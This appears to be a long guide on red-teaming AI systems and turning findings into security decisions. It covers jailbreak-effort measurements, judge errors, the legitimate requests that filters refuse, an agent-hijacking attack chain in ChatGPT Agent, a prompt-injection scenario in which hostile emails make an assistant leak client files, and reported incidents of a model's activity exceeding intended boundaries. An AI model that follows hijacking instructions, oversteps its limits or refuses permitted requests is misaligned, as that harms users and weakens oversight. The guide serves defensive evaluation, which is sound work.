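The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares two leading models tested six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first model and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

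The comparison is not fully direct, because the expert found and used an already public weakness in the first model but had to invent a new attack for the second. The 10 minutes for the first model exclude the time somebody else spent discovering that weakness. The improvement is still real, since an attacker could no longer look up a working method.

Progress was also uneven:

- **Between providers.** Some recent models fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours.
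- **Between kinds of request.** Jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biological misuse. A model sometimes answered barred requests without any jailbreak at all.
- **Between closed and open models.** AISI saw little progress where attackers can change the weights.

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. An owner therefore can't assume that the newest model is the safest, or that a model that resists questions about viruses will also protect customers' data.

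Those tests cover models released up to October 2025. In 2026, testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. This shows only that this team needed more than 74 hours for this task. It doesn't establish a tenfold improvement over AISI's 7 hours, because the testers were seeking software attacks instead of biological information, worked for a different organisation, and stopped without succeeding.

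#### What hours leave out

The time needed to develop an attack depends on who is doing it. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert to develop a similar attack. A specialist who has spent months on the same company's models might need less time than the expert. Along with the time taken, a report should give the testers' experience and what they knew about the safeguards.

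Luck also affects how long a team takes to find a jailbreak. Suppose a team is equally likely to find one in any given hour, and needs seven hours on average. It has about a one in four chance of finding one within two hours, and about a one in seven chance of needing more than 14. With only one time per model, we can't tell whether a twofold difference comes from difficulty or luck, although luck is a much less likely explanation for a fortyfold difference. Times from several teams working separately would give a better estimate.

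Hours are a poor measure of effort when an attack is automated, because a program can send thousands of attempts overnight unattended. The reviewer should also record the number of queries, the computing cost and the time people spent setting up the program. Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red partly because human red-teaming couldn't keep pace with new models. They also report that OpenAI's latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests, so those tests can't show further improvement.

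Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took 7 hours to develop, others may be able to copy it in 10 minutes the next day, and can keep using it until the developer blocks it. The jailbreak may also work on other products, since attacks that beat robust models often beat weaker ones. Hours therefore mainly measure the first attacker's effort. The risk from later attackers depends on how far the attack spreads and how quickly the system's owner can respond.

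### Errors by automatic judges

An automatic judge can miss successful attacks or count failed ones as successes, and the second mistake distorts the measured success rate more when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts succeed, and the judge detects 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 2% of the failures. It reports 90 real successes and 198 false ones, so the measured rate is 2.88% instead of 1%, and more than two-thirds of the reported successes are false.

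If the reviewer knows the judge's error rates, the true rate can be estimated as

(m − f) ÷ (s − f)

where m is the measured rate, f is the share of failures that the judge wrongly flags, and s is the share of successes that it recognises. Here that is (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 1%. The estimate is fragile when m is close to f. If the judge's false alarms were really 2.5% and not 2%, the same measured rate would imply a true rate of about 0.4%.

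If people instead check everything the judge flags, they will read 288 transcripts in this example and find the 90 real successes, but not the ten that the judge missed. If they also read a random 300 of the 9,712 attempts it passed and find no successes, the 3/n limit is 1%, so the judge could still have missed nearly 100. A sample this small can reveal that a judge misses many successes, but it can't confirm a very low success rate.

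A judge may also favour certain answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that a Claude model had written them. A developer that uses its own model to grade its own model's answers should at least have a different model, or a person, regrade a sample. Anthropic's tests of harmful requests have the opposite bias because it deliberately made the grading strict, and some answers that count as failures actively discouraged the user from doing harm.

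Judging is more reliable when the test produces a result that can be checked directly. A program can check the mail server to see whether a file was sent out, or the disk to see whether it was encrypted, without relying on a language model's opinion. An attack on a chatbot usually aims to get an answer, and a judge has to decide whether that answer would help an attacker. A judge that knows no chemistry may count a fluent recipe with the wrong ingredients as a success. AISI says its own measure has this limit, since it records whether the model complied, not whether the information was accurate.

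A test's set-up can be wrong even when every judgement of its results is right. Gray Swan discovered that some of its earlier tests of Claude models, labelled as runs without step-by-step reasoning, had left the reasoning on because a default setting had changed. The reviewer should save the settings the system actually used as well as those in the test plan.

### The cost in refused requests

As in tests of spoof detection, reviewers need to report a second figure alongside the success rate, in this case the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses.

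Wrongly blocking even a small share of legitimate requests can affect many people. Suppose a service gets a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter stops 950 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate requests, or 9,990. The filter stops 95% of the attacks, but about 91% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

Anthropic tested its coding agent with 61 malicious and 61 legitimate prompts, running each ten times without extra filters. Mythos 5.1 refused more of the malicious attempts than Opus 5 (90.3% versus 83.6%) but helped with fewer of the legitimate ones (98.4% versus 99.7%). The difference on legitimate requests is small enough that a few prompts could explain it.

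The total number of blocks is a poor substitute for this measurement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. The drop could mean that the new filter makes fewer mistakes or that it lets more malicious requests through. To find out, reviewers have to read a sample of the requests that the old filter blocked and the new one allows, then run new attacks against the new filter.

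The legitimate requests in the test should resemble the owner's real traffic and include awkward cases, such as a security team asking how a particular attack works or a nurse asking about a fatal dose. If the test set contains only requests for holiday plans and recipes, almost any filter will pass. The reviewer should also count requests that the system diverts to a weaker model or answers only in part, because those users don't get what they asked for either.

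## Turning findings into security decisions

An attack that works once in 100 attempts can justify switching one system off today, while another system with the same weakness can reasonably stay in use for years. The decision also depends on how much harm each success would do and how many attempts to expect. The owner should weigh these factors and decide, because the owner answers for the consequences and knows what the business would lose without the system. The reviewer can advise, but a reviewer who chooses the fix will later have to judge their own choice.

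### Six steps from finding to decision

1. Confirm the finding on the live system. The reviewer repeats the attack there with a harmless goal, and a colleague who didn't find the attack tries to reproduce it from the written steps.
2. State the harm if someone uses the attack, in a sentence that names who loses what. "Vulnerable to prompt injection" gives a board nothing to weigh. "A stranger can obtain any client's file from the shared folders" does.
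3. Combine the harm with the system's exposure. The owner estimates how many attempts attackers will make in a year, what they learn from each one, and whether they can reuse an attack that works.
4. Choose a response, and a temporary one if the first will take time. The consultancy can stop its assistant from sending email this afternoon, while engineers spend a month on something better.
5. Name the person who accepts the risk that remains. It should be someone with the authority to switch the system off. The record should include a date when the acceptance expires and any events that would end it sooner, such as a new permission for the assistant.
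6. Retest. The reviewer reruns the old attack and then attacks the fix. If more risk remains than the named person accepted, the owner goes back to choosing a response.

Leading AI companies' published safety policies are often vague about who makes decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and the researchers found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. The scores cover only published policies, so some companies may have clearer internal rules.

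Companies working to a launch date may also skip the retest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5, so the public had only OpenAI's assurance that the model was safe to release.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

A finding can look harmless until someone combines it with another. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025).

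Early access to the product helped CAISI's team understand its design, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new conventional software vulnerabilities. The team first thought the product's other protections would stop an attacker from using either one, but further analysis showed that combining both with an agent hijacking attack, in which hostile content takes control of the agent, could bypass those protections.

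The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. CAISI reported them to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

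CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the two flaws were useless, while OpenAI attributes that view to CAISI. Whoever made the mistake, an owner who graded the flaws separately would probably have given both the lowest priority. Before dismissing a finding as harmless, the reviewer should check whether any other known weakness would make it usable, and check again when a new weakness turns up.

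OpenAI could probably act so fast because two parts of the attack relied on ordinary software bugs, which engineers know how to patch, and blocking one part can stop the whole attack. OpenAI didn't disclose what it changed or whether CAISI tested the fix. If OpenAI repaired only the software, the hijacking technique could still work when combined with a future bug.

From May to August 2025, AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. The teams met roughly once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including some on settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded by changing the product, changing how it enforced its policies, and training its filters further.

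By the end, AISI still found universal jailbreaks, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. AISI's testers could continue because OpenAI had turned off account bans for them. OpenAI expects a real attacker would probably be banned before finishing. That prediction is reasonable, but it depends on the bans working, which these tests didn't measure.

### What each response changes

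Some responses reduce the chance that an attack works. Others reduce the number of attempts or the harm that follows.

| Response | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold or withdraw the system | Attackers lose their target | The owner loses all the benefit, and can't recall published weights |
| Restrict users | Fewer people can attack, and the owner knows who they are | It doesn't stop strangers who write emails or web pages that the system reads |
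| Remove a tool or permission | A successful attack does less harm | Users lose a function, and attackers may find another route |
| Require human approval | Someone can stop a harmful action | People who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them |
| Separate untrusted content from powerful actions | Hostile text can't set off the action | It suits only some tasks |
| Limit queries | Attackers get fewer tries | Attackers may open new accounts or practise on a copy |
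| Monitor accounts | Attackers have less time before someone stops them | The first success may already do the damage |
| Retrain the model | Known attacks work less often | New attacks may still work, and the model may become less useful |
| Accept the risk | Nothing, except that someone answers for it | The risk may grow without anyone noticing |

The success rate of attacks matters much less if the owner removes a permission from the system. An owner who retrains the model instead has to keep measuring that rate, because retraining protects the system only until attackers find a new method that works.

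The consultancy could separate untrusted content from powerful actions by running two copies of the model. The first reads incoming email, has no tools, and can only fill in a form with fixed choices, such as whether the sender wants a meeting and on which date. The second can use the calendar but sees only the form, so a hostile email could at worst book a false meeting. If an engineer later adds a free-text field to the form, hostile instructions can pass through it to the second copy. A simpler version withdraws the assistant's permission to send anything once it has read an outside email, until the user starts a new session.

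Owners of AI systems can also rely too heavily on one safeguard. VentureBeat reported that the research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities. FAR.AI still criticised the design because its safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the agent as it worked, so much of the protection could be lost if the monitoring failed.

### Setting the urgency with SSVC

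An owner with a dozen findings has to decide which to deal with first. Many security teams use a decision tree for this. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, a page from the US government's cybersecurity agency, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created the method with the agency in 2019. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, publishes several versions. The one for organisations that install fixes, in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, has four questions:

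- **Exploitation.** Is there no sign of an attack, a publicly known method, or reliable evidence that real attackers are using the flaw?
- **System exposure.** Is it small (a local program or a tightly controlled network), controlled (a networked service with some restrictions), or open (the internet, or another network where the owner can't plausibly restrict access)?
- **Automatable.** Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
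- **Human impact.** Taking danger to people and damage to the organisation's essential work together, is the harm low, medium, high or very high?

The answers lead to one of four priorities, which, unlike a CVSS score, specify when to act. *Defer* means doing nothing at present, and *scheduled* means acting at the next regular maintenance. *Out-of-cycle* means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. *Immediate* means putting everyone on the fix and, if necessary, pausing normal operations.

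If an attack method is public, attackers can automate it, and its impact is high, the priority is "scheduled" for systems with small or controlled exposure and "out-of-cycle" for systems with open exposure. Once real attackers start using the method, the priority rises to "out-of-cycle" for systems with small or controlled exposure and "immediate" for those with open exposure.

The four questions in SSVC allow 72 combinations of answers. Of these, 42 lead to "scheduled" and only three to "immediate". All three involve open exposure and attacks already under way. Changing exposure from small to open, with the other answers fixed, raises the priority by one step in half of the cases and doesn't change it in the rest. Exposure therefore matters, but evidence of real attacks often matters more.

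### Adapting SSVC where no complete patch exists

CERT/CC designed this tree for an organisation that has a patch and must decide when to install it, but a weakness in a model often has no patch. OpenAI expects to work on prompt injection for years and, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*, thinks it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Digital Watch's *Atlas agent mode fortifies OpenAI’s ChatGPT security* describes a typical response, in which OpenAI gave its Atlas browser a newly trained model and stronger safeguards after automated red-teaming, but still expected attacks to continue.

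When no patch is available, CERT/CC advises either accepting the risk or mitigating the flaw, for instance by shutting down a service or adding controls. A mitigation can change an answer in the decision tree. For example, a good firewall rule may reduce exposure from open to controlled, which may be enough to lower the priority, but only until someone changes the rule.

This advice carries over to AI systems, but an owner should adapt the tree in four ways.

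First, retraining and filters should count as mitigations. In SSVC, installing a patch completes the analysis, although CERT/CC warns that later updates can bring a flaw back. Retraining usually makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out, so the finding should stay open, with a date set for the next test.

The owner should also hesitate to answer "none" to the question about exploitation. CERT/CC treats a flaw with a well-known method of exploitation like one with a published attack. Anyone can read about how prompt injection works, even if the exact wording that worked against the consultancy's assistant is still secret.

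Exposure should reflect how attackers can reach the model. The malware detector is a local program, which makes its exposure small by CERT/CC's definition, but attackers can buy a copy and practise on it, so the owner should grade it as open. Exposure counts as controlled only if the restriction reliably interrupts the attack, and a filter that stops nine attacks in ten doesn't qualify.

Finally, the tree doesn't include an attack's success rate. An attack that works 1% of the time should usually count as automatable if repeating it takes little money or effort, even though an analyst might think it too unreliable. A program that can make 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

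### One finding and four decisions

Suppose reviewers find that attacks on each of the four example systems succeed 1% of the time. The attempt counts below are invented, and the calculations treat attempts as independent. The last column gives the SSVC priority, using the adaptations above.

| System | Invented number of attempts | Result at 1% per attempt | Decision | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
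| Email assistant | 200 hostile emails a month | 87% chance of at least one breach each month | Remove the permission to send files outside the firm | Out-of-cycle |
| Inspection classifier | Two doctored batches a year | 2% chance of a success each year | Keep it, and check some brackets by hand | Scheduled |
| Support chatbot | 5,000 hostile messages a month | About 50 successes a month | Accept, up to a stated limit | Scheduled |
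| Malware detector | As many as attackers like, in private | Someone will find a file that gets through | Harden the model and update it faster | Out-of-cycle |

#### The email assistant

The consultancy could lose a client over a single breach. If it would tolerate a 5% chance of a breach in a year and receives 2,400 hostile emails in that time, the attack success rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 47,000. Retraining that cut the rate to 1 in 1,000 would still leave a 91% chance of a breach within the year.

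The consultancy couldn't verify such a low rate either. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 47,000, the reviewer would have to make about 140,000 attempts without success, but the agreed scope allows only 2,000. The consultancy should therefore remove the assistant's permission to send files outside the firm and block links in its summaries that could leak information. Staff can attach the files themselves, which takes a few minutes a day. The managing partner then accepts the remaining risks, such as the chance that a hostile email produces a misleading summary.

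#### The inspection classifier

A 2% chance per year is low, but a cracked brake bracket could kill someone. Withdrawing the classifier might not make anyone safer, because people who inspect brackets all day miss cracks too. A better response is to have inspectors check a randomly chosen one in ten brackets by hand.

If a doctored batch contains 30 cracked brackets, the inspectors have about a 96% chance of picking at least one. Provided they recognise every cracked bracket they pick, the chance that such a batch gets past both the classifier and the inspectors in a year falls to about 0.08%. The contractor can install an improved model at the next quarterly update.

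The hand checks also protect the manufacturer if its estimate of two attempts is wrong. A supplier who doctored 50 weekly batches would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. With hand checks, the inspectors would probably discover the fraud the first time a doctored batch got through.

#### The support chatbot

The retailer can expect about 50 successful attacks a month, but most do little harm. If each takes $20 of staff time to sort out, they cost $1,000 a month. A new filter that stopped half of them would save $500 a month. If it also refused 1% of 100,000 ordinary questions, 1,000 customers a month would go without an answer.

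The retailer may reasonably decide against the filter and accept the risk. The head of customer service signs the acceptance, and staff read a sample of conversations each month to check the estimate. The acceptance ends if successful attacks exceed 200 a month, or if the retailer gives the chatbot access to customers' orders. Someone must also be able to take the chatbot offline, even at a weekend, in case an offensive answer spreads widely.

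#### The malware detector

Even a 1% attack success rate leaves a system poorly protected if attackers can test files on a private copy. An attacker who tests 50 altered files a minute will find one that gets through in about two minutes on average, and that file will pass on every machine that runs the same version. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would lengthen the search to about 20 minutes, which would deter few attackers.

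The company should assume that attackers will find a working file. It can train the model to resist such alterations, so that finding one takes much more work. For machines with a connection, it can add a second check on its own servers, where attackers can't test files unseen. It can also speed up its updates. For this product, the time to an update is a more useful figure than the success rate. If a new malicious file reaches 500 machines a day, an update that takes three days leaves 1,500 machines exposed, while one that takes six hours leaves 125.

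### Deciding whether to release a model

The developer of a powerful language model has to make this kind of decision before anyone outside has used the product. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps:

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and on what assumptions. For example, a policy that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so with the model.
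2. It lists its safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful answers, some keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and others keep the first two effective over time.
3. It gathers evidence that they work, such as red-team results, and has outsiders either collect that evidence or assess it.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to. AISI also recommends showing this justification to outsiders for criticism.

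A developer that follows these steps still has to decide how much evidence is enough. AISI explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that developers need thresholds on their measurements before test results can settle a decision. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one way to set and use them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the paper's example, an imaginary developer argues that its assistant adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm from large-scale misuse by novices.

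#### From red-team hours to risk

Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-team member then tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many requests succeed as the hours spent increase. An answer scores 0 if it is useless and 1 if it is as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. The red-team members should be more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for, and well paid for each success.

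The developer tests account bans separately. If it actually banned the testers, they would spend their time opening new accounts rather than looking for jailbreaks. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A second team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The developer then estimates the yearly risk as

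R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of people who attempt the harm each year, and D is the expected damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral averages that chance over everyone who tries.

The safeguards affect p(t) by making the work take longer. A novice who sends Q requests a day needs r ÷ Q days to make r requests of an unguarded model. With safeguards, reaching the same chance of success takes

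r ÷ Q + E(r)

days, where E(r) is the time spent getting those requests past the safeguards, as estimated from the red team's results.

In this example with invented figures, ten people a year attempt some harm. Each needs to make 100 requests and makes five a day, which takes 20 days with an unguarded model. Six in ten would keep going that long, and those who finish have a 5% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.3 a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only one person in ten would keep going for the full 80, the expected number falls to 0.05 a year.

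Some of that risk would exist without the assistant. Suppose the work would then take 200 days and 4% of people would persist, which gives 0.02 successes a year. The assistant adds 0.03 successes a year with safeguards and 0.28 without them. If the developer has set its limit at 0.1 extra successes a year, it can release the assistant only with the safeguards.

#### After release

The imaginary developer also commits to keep testing after release. Its red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, and may buy them on black markets as a real attacker could. If the risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

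Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, but they show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold because novices still need time to do the work, so one month is short enough.

Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make where a few requests can do great damage, or where the damage comes too fast for a developer to react. A single email could make the consultancy's assistant leak a file, so a month to respond would be far too long. The method also assumes that the developer can restrict access later, which rules out open-weight models.

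The result depends heavily on guesses about how many people would try and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest cautious estimates but note that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Writing the calculation out is still useful because a reviewer can dispute a particular number, such as the 60 days, and see whether the decision changes.

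A developer can't use red-team results this way unless it has decided how much risk it will accept. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining that level of risk. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which leaves a company free to reach almost any decision after seeing the results.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

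The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined what AI companies did about problems that outsiders reported. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports, containing 1,120 distinct findings about leading models, that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 of the findings as adverse results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

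They then looked for responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings counted as having no response. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. Security teams sometimes have good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed description of a fix can help attackers. Companies also had only about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared. The sample includes only published reports, so it misses problems that evaluators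 reported privately and companies fixed before anyone wrote about them.

The study is stronger evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted. The researchers documented some use in government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding government action in one case.

The Belfer Center study recommends formal mechanisms for responding to findings, fixing the problems and verifying the fixes, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport. Until a law requires these mechanisms for AI, a reviewer can ask for them in the contract. The system's owner would answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date, stating the chosen response, who accepted the remaining risk, and when the reviewer can retest.

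## Reporting the findings and deciding when to repeat the review

Most people who rely on a review never meet the reviewer. For example, a client might ask the consultancy whether a hostile email could expose its files and receive a PDF in reply. To judge the answer, the client needs to know what the reviewer tested, what happened, and whether anything has changed since.

### What a usable report contains

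A client who reads only that "the assessment found no critical issues" can't tell how thoroughly the reviewer tested the system or what would have counted as critical. A reviewer could truthfully write that sentence after ten days of skilled attacks or after an afternoon with a list of old jailbreaks.

A useful conclusion, with invented results, might read:

> The review tested the claim that an outsider who can only send email cannot get the assistant to send a client's file, or anything from it, outside the firm. This was false when testing began. From 1 to 12 March, three testers sent 2,000 hostile emails to a copy of version 2.3. Twenty got the assistant to release client material, 14 through attachments and six through links in summaries. The consultancy then removed the assistant's permission to send files outside the firm and blocked the links. On 22 and 23 March, the testers resent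 the 20 emails and tried 400 new ones designed to get around these changes. None released anything, and the testers found no other permission setting that would let material leave the firm. The company that hosts the model declined to switch off its filter, so the testers do not know how the model behaves without it. The review did not cover poisoning of the host's training data, theft of the model or attacks by staff. A hostile email can still produce a misleading summary, and the managing partner has accepted that risk until 30 September. The test results hold only while the version and the recorded settings stay the same.

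The removed permission should reassure the client more than the 400 failed emails, which are consistent with a success rate as high as 0.75%. The reviewer should therefore explain which evidence supports each conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also want enough documentation for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps.

The full report needs more detail than the conclusion, including:

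- every setting, and which safeguards were on. OpenAI (2026) notes that outside testers sometimes use special configurations with lowered safeguards, which behave differently from the public product.
- the access the reviewer asked for, what the owner refused, and why. If a company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as in financial auditing.
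- the testers' experience, hours, queries and prior knowledge of the system, and who chose and paid them.
- the methods that failed as well as those that worked, with the definition of an attempt.
- the status of each weakness, what the owner still has to do, and the evidence that a fix worked.
- anything that went wrong during the test. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries.

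Published reports often omit such details. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025. Only seven specified the testers' access and resources, and only three gave details of how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Many of the 20 were developers' papers about their own models and were not written as audit reports. But all seven reports from outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, scored zero on selection and payment. The scores measure what the reports disclosed, so a report with a low score may still describe good tests.

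Citing official guidance doesn't fill these gaps. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on automated tests of what models can do. The network is made up of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. Its guidance expressly excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow all of it without attempting an attack.

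### Who sees which version

The engineers need the exact text of every attack that worked, but publishing that text would help attackers. The reviewer can put working attacks in a separate annex that only the people fixing and retesting the system can open.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that the board and the relevant executives receive the full report. Directors also need a page or two in plain language on what an attacker could do, who would be harmed, what the board must decide and who has accepted the remaining risk. The reviewer should write this summary, because a product team that wants to launch has a reason to soften it.

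A regulator may need the full report, depending on the law. Otherwise, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving relevant government bodies a lightly redacted copy. The reviewer should list the redactions so that officials can ask about them.

The public summary should include the claim, the scope, the dates, the conclusion, the remaining risk and the conditions. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish its own summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. For the email assistant, a fair summary would disclose that 20 emails had worked before the fix, but not their contents. If the consultancy and the reviewer disagree about a redaction, the person named in their contract to settle disputes can decide.

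### Reporting a flaw that affects other companies

Suppose the email assistant's model obeys instructions hidden in a certain kind of table. The consultancy can protect itself by removing a permission, but the host's other customers are still exposed, and the same trick may work on rival models. Publishing the trick would warn everyone affected, but it would also inform attackers. Keeping it secret would leave the other companies unprotected against anyone who discovers it independently.

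The reviewer may struggle to find out whom to tell about a flaw. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who finds a widespread flaw therefore has to report it separately to each company.

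FLARE-AI is an attempt at a single form for reporting AI flaws. Following Longpre and others (2025), it accepts reports of any kind of flaw, whether or not the flaw has caused harm. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise the reporter fills in at least six fields and can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The software suggests recipients based on the affected model, and by default it stores nothing.

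Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about their flaw-reporting system, and several organisations have committed to connecting their own systems to it. In June 2026 it was still a demonstration, and the researchers had not yet measured whether it increased reporting or sped up fixes. They also acknowledge that collecting unpatched flaws in one place would attract attackers. Storing nothing centrally reduces that danger, but a working attack sent to 30 recipients can leak from any of them.

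*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would send each report to the organisations subscribed to its labels. Meta might subscribe to the label for one of its Llama models, and a government agency to the one for cybersecurity. Reports would then reach companies the reporter had not thought of, but someone would have to run each centre and check who subscribes.

Until such a service is well established, the reviewer can send the full details to the host and to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and tell other developers the type of attack and how to test for it. The contract must allow this. The reviewer should also tell every recipient whether the flaw is already public or soon will be, because recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this matters greatly when they set priorities.

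The reviewer shouldn't test the trick on rival products without permission. The contract with the consultancy doesn't protect the reviewer from other companies, which may suspend the reviewer's accounts or sue. Brundage and colleagues want testers who follow responsible disclosure practices to have "safe harbours", which are legal or company promises not to punish good-faith research.

Reviewers usually publish the details of an ordinary software bug once a patch is available. A weakness in a model may never have a complete fix, so the reviewer can publish its effects and the best protection but withhold the working attack text. This makes the finding hard for outsiders to check, but the reviewer can show the text to another trusted tester. An agreed deadline for publishing the general description prevents an indefinite delay if the developer does nothing. Some people will keep using old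 copies of open-weight models, so the warning should describe protections they can add themselves.

### When the conclusion expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors attach written assumptions to each finding, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the system. A finding would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true. None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined explicitly stated such conditions.

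The difficulty is deciding which changes matter, and Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus yet. Corrected spelling in a help page shouldn't cancel a review of the retailer's chatbot. A workable rule is to suspend a finding if the change could give attackers a new way in, more attempts, more feedback or more to gain. These events usually qualify:

- A new model version may fall to attacks that the old one resisted. The reviewer needs to repeat the tests of the model and its filters, but a permission that blocks outgoing files still blocks them.
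- A new tool or data source creates a route that nobody has tested. If the email assistant starts reading a public web form, people can attack it without sending an email.
- Wider access brings more attackers and more attempts, as when a staff tool becomes a customer service.
- Leaked weights let attackers practise in private, so any finding that relied on limiting their queries lapses.
- A newly published attack may work on the system even though nothing in it has changed. The owner should try the attack within days.
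- An incident may show that the claim is false or that an assumption was wrong. If staff took three days to notice a leak, a finding that they would notice within an hour can't stand.

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend identifying which earlier conclusions a change could affect and checking whether the evidence still supports them. The owner doesn't have to repeat the whole review after every change.

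### Connecting the inspection classifier to the internet

In the earlier review of the brake-bracket classifier, the chance of a doctored batch getting past both the model and the hand checks came to about 0.08% a year. This assumed an isolated network and a dishonest supplier who could try two batches.

Suppose the factory connects the network to the internet so that the contractor can update the model remotely. The model, camera and brackets stay the same, but someone who steals the contractor's password can now copy the model file and try thousands of markings on it at home. Suppose the best marking works on real brackets 60% of the time, which is an invented figure. Two doctored batches then have an 84% chance of fooling the classifier at least once. The chance that one also gets past the hand checks rises to about 5%, roughly 60 times the earlier figure. An intruder could also replace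 the model with one that passes every bracket.

The old test results are still correct, but they no longer support the conclusion. The reviewer now has to test the remote login, check whether staff would notice a replaced file, and attack the model with full access to its parameters. The reviewer should also make new test brackets with the most effective markings from that attack.

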